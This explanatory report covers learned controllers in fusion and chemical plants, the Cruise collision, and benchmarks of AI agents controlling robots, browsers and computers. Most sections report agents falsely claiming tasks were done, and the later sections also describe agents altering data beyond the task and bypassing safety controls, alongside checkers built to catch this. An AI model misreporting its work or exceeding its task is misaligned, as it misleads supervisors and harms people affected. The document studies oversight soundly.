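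### Where learned controllers stand in 2026

Fusion research has moved furthest from simulation to real machines. In results published in 2022, DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory first controlled a tokamak's plasma with a learned policy. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a common framework for running trained models on a larger American tokamak. The paper reports five successful experiments and mentions four more. PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, according to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, while an attentive operator needs seconds.

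On the same tokamak, the company Next Step Fusion has tested a policy that turns raw magnetic sensor readings directly into coil commands, as NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion* describes. Conventional systems usually work out the plasma's shape first, so this policy removes an intermediate result that people could have inspected.

The policy on EXL-50U has controlled more than ten real discharges. In the seven that Xing and colleagues analysed, the plasma's average distance from its target was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as with the conventional controller, and the policy used less coil effort. It acted only in set time windows and the conventional controller ran the rest of each discharge, so supervisors could always tell which controller was acting. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) also reports precise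 shaping of real plasma, but leaves routine operation to future work.

Reactor control is much further from use. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write movements for a simulated reactor's control rods. The share of its attempts that brought the power within 1 percent of the target rose from 6 percent with 1,000 training examples to 92 percent with 100,000. The training examples were balanced across four ways of moving the rods, but the model used a single group of rods 95 percent of the time. The study covered only a single adjustment under normal conditions, without faulty sensors.

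Industry has used learned controllers where the process is slow enough for people to take over. In 2018, Google let trained models set the cooling in some of its data centres, and the local control system checked each instruction against its own limits. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR ran a real distillation column with a learned controller for 35 days, and the plant adopted it for regular use the following year. Most published work on learned controllers for transmission grids has used simulations, including competitions that the French grid operator RTE began in 2019.

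### One command through four stages

In OperAItor, ordinary controllers still run a simulated acetone plant, and a language model supervises them when something fails. The model can change targets, reduce production or start a spare pump, but it cannot set a valve directly or switch off the protective system. For each input to the plant, the simulator separately records what the ordinary controller requested, what that request became after the model's decision, what the protective system demanded, and what the equipment delivered.

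The plant's reactor gives off hydrogen, which leaves through a vent valve. In one fault, the valve gradually loses capacity until it can open only 20 percent. The table shows what happens to a command sent to that valve as the pressure rises. The first two percentages are invented, and the other two follow from the simulator's rules.

| Stage | What happens | Vent opening |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory request | The pressure controller responds to the rising pressure | 70% |
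| Supervisory decision | The language model lowers the pressure target, so the controller asks for more | 85% |
| Protective override | At 4 bar, the protective system demands a fully open vent | 100% |
| Input that reaches the plant | The damaged valve opens as far as it can | 20% |

The first three stages have worked correctly, and a display of any of them would suggest that the vent is wide open. Only a measurement at the valve or in the process would expose the fault. The protective system also stops the heating and opens a separate valve to release gas, so it does not depend on the vent alone.

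The monitor took 8.5 minutes to confirm a slowly failing vent, compared with 2 minutes for a failed pump. It might have taken longer if its readings had not included the eight controllers' outputs, which can reveal masking before the pressure does.

Vyas and Mercangöz tested 20 combinations of faults. Without a language model, the plant stopped in 18 of them. They then tried four models with various checks on each proposed action. The table shows how many of the 20 runs ended in a stop. GPT-5 nano appears twice because it could act again every five minutes in one set of runs, but only after a new event, such as a serious alarm, in the other.

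| Check before acting | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano, by event | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Same model as judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the plant | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Written rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Written rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Every model prevented some stops even without a further check. Checks made the most difference when GPT-5 nano could keep intervening and when Llama, the smallest openly available model, was used. In both cases, having the model judge its own proposal made results worse. Each combination ran only once, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance.

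The unchecked failures show that an action that looks sensible can do harm elsewhere. When a drum was leaking, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, so the ordinary controller drew out more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when there was no intervention. In a run with the failing vent, repeated cuts in production and changes to the pressure target drained the same drum and stopped the plant after the vent had recovered.

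The simulator also paused while the models worked, which made the slower checks look better than they would in a running plant. A failed pump on the distillation column could stop the plant in just under seven minutes. Mistral averaged 6 minutes 45 seconds per decision when it used the plant simulation as its check, so with two more minutes for detection, it would have acted too late in a running plant. But all four models were far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which might choose better actions. In the four cases of lost cooling, no single action the researchers tested kept the plant within its limits, so even a leading model could not have rescued the plant by choosing one of them.

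### Checking an action before it happens

The written rules in OperAItor require the model to cite evidence from a trusted record of measurements and alarms, name the hazard, and follow the plant's procedures. The model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. These rules can stop an unauthorised or poorly supported action, but they do not predict its effect, so a simulation runs the proposed action forward for 30 minutes and compares the result with doing nothing.

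GURU, which the American company MSBAI built, combines both kinds of check. Trained models propose actions, written rules enforce hard limits, and an established physics calculation determines the final decision. Grosvenor and colleagues' strongest results are in aircraft simulation and satellite tracking, while a version for controlling small reactors is still a plan. PACMAN uses simpler checks on a real machine. It limits every command to a set range and sends none if essential measurements are missing. If two controllers issue conflicting commands, it sends neither and alerts the operators. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action.

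Another arrangement, called Simplex, keeps a simpler, trusted controller ready to take over from the learned one. The switch must happen while the simpler controller can still recover. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted this idea to cars in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*. Their main driving system and its simpler backup use different methods, so that one error is less likely to disable both, but they share steering and brakes.

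None of these checks can show what happens after the command goes out. If the tank's valve has jammed, the tank will overflow even if the trusted controller takes over at the right moment. A simulation starts from measurements that may be wrong and assumes that equipment works when it may have failed. OperAItor's simulation avoided both problems because it was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current faults, but a real plant has no such copy.

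A prediction can still help to confirm the action afterwards. Suppose a physics model assumes the vent is working properly and predicts that opening it further will lower the pressure from 3.3 to 3.1 bar in ten minutes. If the pressure is 3.4 bar by then, either the command failed or the model is wrong, and both possibilities need attention. GURU already uses the difference between forecast and observation to detect unusual behaviour in satellites. Plants that simulate actions before approving them could keep each prediction and raise an alarm when the process departs from it.

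### Finding where a deviation began

Such an alarm does not identify the cause, which could be a change in the equipment, a faulty sensor, a bad choice by the controller or a person stepping in. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark to test whether software can tell these causes apart. The researchers took records of a simulated household robot carrying out tasks correctly and added one deviation to each, producing 1,918 altered records.

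| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| The world | An object moves to another place |
| The robot's observation | A sensor misidentifies an object |
| The robot's decisions | It repeats the same action in a loop |
| The rules | The fridge becomes locked partway through |
| Who is in control | A person takes over for a few steps |

Each record has labels for the type of deviation, the part of the system affected, the step at which it began, who or what was responsible, and the mechanism. Three people reviewed a sample of the records and confirmed 98 percent of the labels they checked. However, they saw the proposed label first, and judging a proposed label is easier than working out the cause unaided.

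In the first results, one model found the exact step where the deviation began in 98 percent of cases, because a field in the record stayed empty until that step. With that field blanked out, its success rate fell to 22 percent. Only the second figure is useful, because a real system's log may not contain such a field.

Without the field, the best model scored 0.76 out of 1 for identifying the affected part, where random guessing scores about 0.2. It scored 0.87 for who was responsible but only about 0.5 for the mechanism. Another model placed the start within one step in 52 percent of cases and within three steps in 67 percent. When it misidentified the affected part, it had usually mixed up a change in the world and a wrong observation of it. A supervisor has to make the same distinction when a valve indicator and a flow meter disagree, and usually needs another measurement to do so.

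The most accurate models also read each record in both directions, so they used later steps to locate the start of a deviation. This works for an investigation after the fact, but not for a supervisor watching live, because the later steps haven't happened yet. The models were scored only on records with a deviation, so the scores don't measure how often they would raise false alarms in normal operation. Zuniga and colleagues acknowledge that their deviations are cleaner than real ones and that nobody has tested the method on industrial plants or vehicles.

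### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

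Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the taxi's data. Their findings, published in January 2024, explain why it moved. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it carried out a manoeuvre that made sense after a side impact but not after the actual collision. It was programmed to pull out of traffic, travelling up to 100 feet if necessary.

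The taxi's sensors recorded evidence that could have corrected the error. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not track them. One rear wheel was spinning against her leg, and the software classified the odd reading as a failed wheel sensor. This second mistake made the taxi stop after 20 feet. Operators at Three Mile Island also found a harmless explanation for a reading that did not fit what they believed was happening.

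A backup like the one Törngren and colleagues proposed would not necessarily have helped. They argued that a failing car should be able to pull over, since stopping at once can be dangerous in a tunnel or a fast lane. In San Francisco, pulling over caused the additional harm. A backup would have had to locate the pedestrian independently. It would have been safer to require that a car that has hit a person stay still until someone confirms that the space beneath it is clear, but the software would first have had to recognise that it had done so.

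The taxi's cameras and recorded data showed how it had actually moved. The first clips to reach Cruise that night ended before the taxi moved again. Staff obtained a longer video early the next morning, and Cruise played it to regulators that day without mentioning the dragging. Connection problems may have kept some regulators from seeing it properly. California's motor vehicle department said it received the full video only on 13 October, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise changed the software in 950 vehicles that November, and a year later it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. Regulators would have learned of the dragging sooner if Cruise had been required to send them the complete recording immediately instead of choosing what to point out.

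### Automated driving since then

Driverless cars have since built up a good average record. Researchers at Waymo, Cruise's main rival, found that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas. But averages like this mostly reflect familiar conditions, and some of Waymo's best-known failures have involved unfamiliar ones.

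In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, because the car's software had wrongly predicted where the truck would go. Minutes later, a second Waymo car running the same software hit the same truck. In any fleet of identical learned controllers, an unusual situation that causes one to fail may cause the others to fail too.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many asked at once that replies were slow and cars blocked junctions. Asking a person works well for rare, separate problems, but distribution shift, where conditions differ from those in the training data, can affect a whole fleet at once. Operators therefore need enough staff for peak demand, or a way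 for cars to wait safely without an answer.

Waymo also had to correct cars that drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district counted 19 cases in the autumn of 2025, and said that at least five came after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. Like a record of any other command, Waymo's record of installing the update could not show that the cars now stopped, and it was footage from cameras on the buses that showed they did not.

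## Can an AI agent's report of its own actions be relied on?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. People use agents to edit files, fill in web forms and, in research, move robot arms. An agent usually ends a task by writing an account of what it did, and a busy supervisor may read nothing else. The account is weak evidence of what actually happened. In a recent set of robot tests, two leading agents claimed success in most of the tasks they failed.

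Suppose the supervisor of the water tank asks an agent to fill it to two metres. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The software gives the model the instruction and a list of tools, such as "open valve" and "read level".
2. The model writes a request to use one of the tools.
3. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from.
4. The model writes more requests in the same way, until it writes a final message to the supervisor instead.

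The model writes its final message the same way it wrote its tool requests, by continuing the text so far. If that text includes a reading of the tank's level, the reading may well shape the message, but the model doesn't have to take one. It can write "The tank is full" after a result that says only "valve command accepted", whether or not any water has arrived, so the message does not confirm that the tank is full. The tool results are better evidence because software outside the model records them, but they show only what each tool measured.

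People write such reports too. An officer on the Royal Majesty told the master about a buoy that the officer had never seen.

### Three ways to be misled

An agent's report can mislead because an action failed, because every action worked but the task still failed, or because the agent accurately describes something other than what the supervisor asked for. In the table, the supervisor asked the agent to fill tank 3 to two metres.

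| The agent's report | What happened | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| "I opened the valve on tank 3" | The valve jammed | A position switch on the valve |
| "I opened the valve, and tank 3 is full" | The valve opened, but so had the drain | The water level in tank 3 |
| "I filled tank 4 to two metres" | The agent filled tank 4 | Comparing the report with the instruction |

An AI agent makes a false completion claim when it reports that a task is done and it is not, for example by reporting "Tank 3 is full" when the tank is not full. A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. If the agent was told to fill tank 3 but reports only on tank 4, and does so accurately, checking its statements one by one would find nothing wrong. Someone has to start from the instruction and look at tank 3.

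### Robots that declared success

In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let two AI agents control robot arms and compared the agents' claims with the results. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. The 30 simulated tasks included solving the Tower of Hanoi, finding a fake coin with a balance and inserting a graphics card into a computer.

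The agents received camera images, depth measurements and the robot's own readings, but not the simulator's record of where everything was. An episode ended only when the agent declared the task done, gave up, or ran out of time or turns, even if it had already reached the goal. A separate program then used the recorded positions of the objects to determine whether the agent had succeeded, and the agent never received the result.

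Each agent ran 1,950 episodes, using 13 ways of commanding the arm. Claude Code succeeded in 70.1 percent and Codex in 72.2 percent. The analysis of their claims used one episode for each combination of task and command method, or 390 per agent. The last two rows of the table cover only 23 of the tasks.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that the agent declared done | 94.6% | 91.8% |
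| Share of those declarations that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a claim of success | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims made without another look | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognised | 70.2% | 80.9% |

These percentages imply that Claude Code failed about 117 times and claimed success in about 96 of those failures. It also claimed success practically every time it succeeded. Its claim was therefore of little use to a supervisor, raising the chance that the task had succeeded from about 70 percent to 74. For Codex, the chance rose from about 72 percent to 78. The absence of a claim was much more informative, because an episode without one had almost certainly failed.

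The agents often had the evidence they needed to report accurately. The software sent them the latest camera images after every reply that moved an arm. To find out whether these images showed the failures, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the final images and the task instruction in a fresh session, without the record of the agent's work. The model recognised most of the false claims, including those Codex had made while using the same model.

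In one episode, Codex had to stand dominoes in a chain leading to a bell. It reported placing four upright dominoes, added that one "fell during handling", and declared the task done. The same model, acting as a judge in a fresh session, recognised that the fallen domino broke the chain. A supervisor could have worked this out from Codex's full report, but not from the word "done" alone. It is unclear why the model did better in a fresh session. It may help that the judge had one question to answer and no earlier plans to continue.

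The judge rarely rejected good work, confirming 95.4 percent of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7 percent of Codex's. If 22 of every 100 Codex claims are false, a judge with these error rates would catch about 18 of them and wrongly reject one true claim. About 5 percent of the claims it accepted would be false.

That is a large improvement, but the judge had an easier test than the agents. Its 23 tasks left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent completed. The judge also relied on the agent's cameras, so it was not an independent check for camera faults.

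The claim rates come from simulation, and the agents did worse with a real arm. On five tasks, Claude Code's success rate fell from 80.0 percent in simulation to 39.4 percent with the real arm, and Codex's fell from 75.4 to 56.9 percent. In one arrangement of real dominoes, Claude Code built a working chain in 27 replies when control returned to it after every movement. When it could combine movements in a program, it ended the episode after five replies, and the chain broke at the first domino.

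### Why checking each action helped little

One remedy is to check every action as it happens. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and placement, using the robot's readings and the cameras. In one version the software reported failed actions to the agent, and in another it also retried them. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for 60 episodes of each version.

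| Version | Failed episodes | False claims of success | Share of failures claimed as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Failed actions reported | 16 | 13 | 81.2% |
| Failed actions reported and retried | 20 | 15 | 75.0% |

The number of false claims hardly changed, although the last column seems to show steady progress. With retries, the share fell only because more episodes failed. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The checks added at most five cents to an average cost of 89 cents an episode, but the retries recovered only 2 of 32 failed grasps.

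Part of the trouble was that the checks were inaccurate, agreeing with human judgements 97.3 percent of the time for grasps but only 80.0 percent for placements. Even perfect checks would have missed many failures, because a robot can pick up and set down every domino successfully and still leave a gap too wide for the chain to fall. Similarly, a valve can open correctly and the tank still not fill because its drain is open.

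A robot can also move exactly as commanded to the wrong place. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and controlling software on 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The agents had to work out where objects were from ordinary camera images. If an agent got a position wrong, the arm could still complete the requested movement. In 280 of the 491 failed attempts, the researchers could not confirm that the robot had ever reached the right area. In another 122, the robot reached the right area but either did not complete the required step or later undid it, for example by dropping an object.

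### How much the claims vary

In Lyu and colleagues' tests, an agent ended an attempt by writing a report and answering yes or no to whether it had succeeded. The table covers the three combinations whose answers they analysed most closely, with 75 attempts each.

| Agent | Failed attempts | Admitted failure | Claimed success | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
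| Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' software | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 |

Most of the three agents' false reports were claims of success. The agents claimed success after 27 of their 99 failures, but reported failure after only 2 of their 126 successes. Every attempt that ended without a claim had run out of time or tool calls, so the missing claims are not evidence of caution. When Claude Opus 5 failed but did give an answer, it claimed success about half the time.

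GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 15 percent of its failures here and 70.9 percent in the other robot tests, although it ran in a version of Codex both times. The tasks and tools differed, and having to answer yes or no may have made it more likely to report failure, but neither study tested that explanation. A supervisor should therefore measure how often an agent falsely claims success on the work it will do, because a rate from other tasks could be badly wrong.

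Agents can also finish a task without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, all released by spring 2026, on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. The models saw only a first-person view, received no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report. The researchers scored the state of the house separately from the report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each brought the house to the required state in about 40 percent of the tasks. Doubao both completed and correctly reported 37.1 percent of the tasks, but InternVL did so for only 17.4 percent. In about half of the tasks it had completed, InternVL kept going, mostly moving around the house, until it ran out of steps.

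Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9 percent of all its episodes. Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, 65 to 88 percent of false success reports came when the model had made no measurable progress towards the goal.

The researchers then told the models when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 13.9 percentage points more of the tasks, and its score for tasks both completed and correctly reported rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its score for completed and correctly reported tasks rose by only 0.9 points, and more of its episodes ended with no report. Feedback on single actions helped some models a great deal, but it did not reliably improve their ability to recognise when a task was done.

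### When the website is wrong

Sometimes an agent's report is wrong because it repeats a false message. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 519 tasks on seven consumer websites that the researchers ran themselves. The agents did each task once on the normal site and once on a version with a planted problem, such as a slow response or a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. The researchers judged success from the data stored on the server.

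In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false success message and finished without checking the order's status. It relied on the message much as the operators at Three Mile Island relied on the valve light. Reloading the order page would have exposed the failure. False success messages like this appeared in 504 runs by the six main agents, and the agents failed 70 percent of those runs.

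Across all the planted problems, 54 to 85 percent of the runs that these agents marked as finished had failed, depending on the agent. These figures do not estimate how often agents fail on ordinary websites, because the researchers chose problems likely to make them fail. But a competent user could get around every problem. On a sample of 140 tasks, people's success rate fell by 10 percentage points when they first used the altered sites, while the agents' rate fell by an average of 22.9 points on the full set.

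### What users' complaints can show

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers have chosen, but users also report false claims by agents in their own work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly from programming communities, and found 4,367 about agents that had carried out a task in an unwanted way. These posts contained 6,623 complaints, of which 679 (10.3 percent) were about agents reporting actions they had never taken. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise.

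This is good evidence that false reports happen outside the laboratory, but it does not show that they happen in 10 percent of tasks, because nobody knows how many tasks the users had given their agents. People tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and they cannot complain about a false report they never discovered. The language model that sorted the posts also missed roughly a third of the problems human readers identified in a test sample.

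To estimate how common each problem was, Mittal and colleagues showed written examples to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had experienced the same thing. Each person judged five of 23 kinds of failure. The ranking of failures by how often people said they had experienced them had almost no correlation with the ranking from the Reddit posts. Asking users to recall failures was also unreliable. Of the 16 people who judged an example of excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked beforehand to recall a failure.

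The participants generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they rated false reports of actions as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions, partly from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. They do make sense for false reports, since a user who believes that a file has changed has little reason to open it. One participant's remedy was to review the actual code changes every time instead of trusting the agent's summary.

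### Checking the required end state

Software can do the same kind of review if it can look up the result. Suppose an agent sends a payment request, the bank makes the payment, and the reply gets lost. Like spacecraft controllers who receive no report, the agent cannot tell whether the command worked. Trying again might pay the bill twice, and giving up might leave it unpaid. A better model cannot solve this by reasoning, because a lost request and a lost reply look the same to the agent.

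*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes two solutions. The agent can look up whether the payment went through, or the bank can make it harmless to send the payment again, for example by accepting each payment number only once.

Wang ran a paired trial to test the effect of looking up the result. Both runs in a pair used the same model, task, starting data and planted fault, but only one let the agent check the system's own record for the required end state. The faults made a tool report success when the required state did not hold, or failure when it did. The table shows how much the check reduced wrong final claims over 144 pairs.

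| Model | Reduction in wrong final claims |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 percentage points |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 percentage points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
| All three together | 27.8 percentage points |

The average does not represent any of the three models. GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it, but its reports were already cautious enough to avoid these particular errors. The null result therefore reflects well on that model's reports, but the check is still needed because when a cautious agent reports that it is unsure whether a payment went through, the supervisor still has to find out.

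In another 27 pairs, a job with several parts had only partly succeeded and the tool overstated the result. The check reduced wrong claims in these pairs by 51.9 points. Partial success is common in office work, where an agent may have updated only 40 of 50 records.

The benefit in daily use would depend on how often tools give wrong reports. If they did so in 2 percent of tasks, a reduction of 27.8 percentage points in those cases would prevent about one wrong claim per 180 tasks. That may justify the check for payments but not for renaming photographs. The agents checked against an authoritative record, so the trial does not show what happens when that record is wrong. Wang did not measure how much delay the check would add in a busy commercial system.

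### A checker that never sees the agent's story

A payment is easy to check because it either exists or it doesn't, but many office tasks have no such simple test. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) builds a general checker for these tasks into an agent that works on a computer's files and programs. When the agent tries to finish, the software starts a separate session of a language model to act as the checker. The checker receives the original instruction and can inspect the machine but cannot edit files. It is not given the agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing, so a persuasive account cannot influence it.

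The checker has to find the result in the place named by the instruction. In one example, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar had only 8, so the checker rejected the work. If the agent had reported writing 14 events to the file, its report would have been true, but it would have described a different action from the one requested. After a rejection, the agent is given the specific problem to fix, and the checker can send the work back up to three times.

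The researchers tested the system with Claude Opus 4.8 on 108 long computer tasks. The agent got 26.9 percent of them completely right with the checker and 23.1 percent without it, a difference of four tasks that may be partly luck. The average score, which gives credit for partly correct work, rose from 57.5 to 61.6 percent with the checker.

The checker's final verdicts show why the gain was small. Three tasks never reached it.

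| Final verdict | Completely correct result | Imperfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |

The checker's rejections were right eight times out of nine, so they deserved attention. A pass was very weak evidence that a result was correct, since only 29 percent of the passed results were completely correct, about the same as for all the results that reached the checker. The table leaves out some of the checker's successes, because it doesn't count problems that the agent fixed after a rejection. Of the 28 tasks the checker sent back, 6 ended completely correct.

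Most of the mistakes that got through were wrong values or misunderstood instructions. Yang and colleagues reviewed all 79 imperfect results and attributed 38 mainly to such errors. If an agent misreads a sales table, a similar model checking its work may well misread it too. In 14 other cases, the checker wrongly accepted something it was designed to catch, such as a file saved in the wrong place. The fresh judge in the robot tests caught failures much better, probably because anyone who knows the task can see that a domino has fallen, while a wrong total in a spreadsheet gives no comparable clue.

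A check written for each task can include the correct values, but someone has to work them out first. That makes sense for a job an agent repeats every night, but much less sense for a single request. The general checker needs no such preparation. Yang and colleagues report that the whole system costs about $7.80 a task, compared with about $72 for the same model working from screenshots. They do not give a separate cost for the checker, and the saving cannot be attributed to it because the rest of the system also differed.

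### Actions nobody asked for

A checker that looks only for the requested result can pass an agent that also did something else. Yin and colleagues' tests therefore list what must stay the same as well as what must change. For example, an agent that has to mark five invoice emails as read fails if it also marks a sixth message. In 18 percent of the classified failures by their six main agents, the agent made every required change but usually also altered data it should have left alone.

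Mittal and colleagues counted 498 user complaints about agents that took actions outside the task and 88 about agents that bypassed a safety or security control. Participants in their study rated bypassing a control as one of the most serious failures and one of the harder ones to notice.

Such actions can also affect people who have never used the agent. Suppose an agent testing a company's purchasing software sends a made-up order to a real supplier. If nobody reads the agent's log for two months, the goods may arrive before anyone at the company learns of the order.

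Such a delay can occur without a false report from the agent, because even a complete and accurate log is no help until a person or a program reads it and recognises that something is wrong.

Checking the requested result would probably not reveal the order either, because an agent can complete its assigned task and also submit a form to a stranger's website. A better safeguard is software outside the model that records every form sent to a real site and raises an alarm if the site is not on an approved list. It could detect an unexpected submission within seconds, or hold it until a person had read and approved it.
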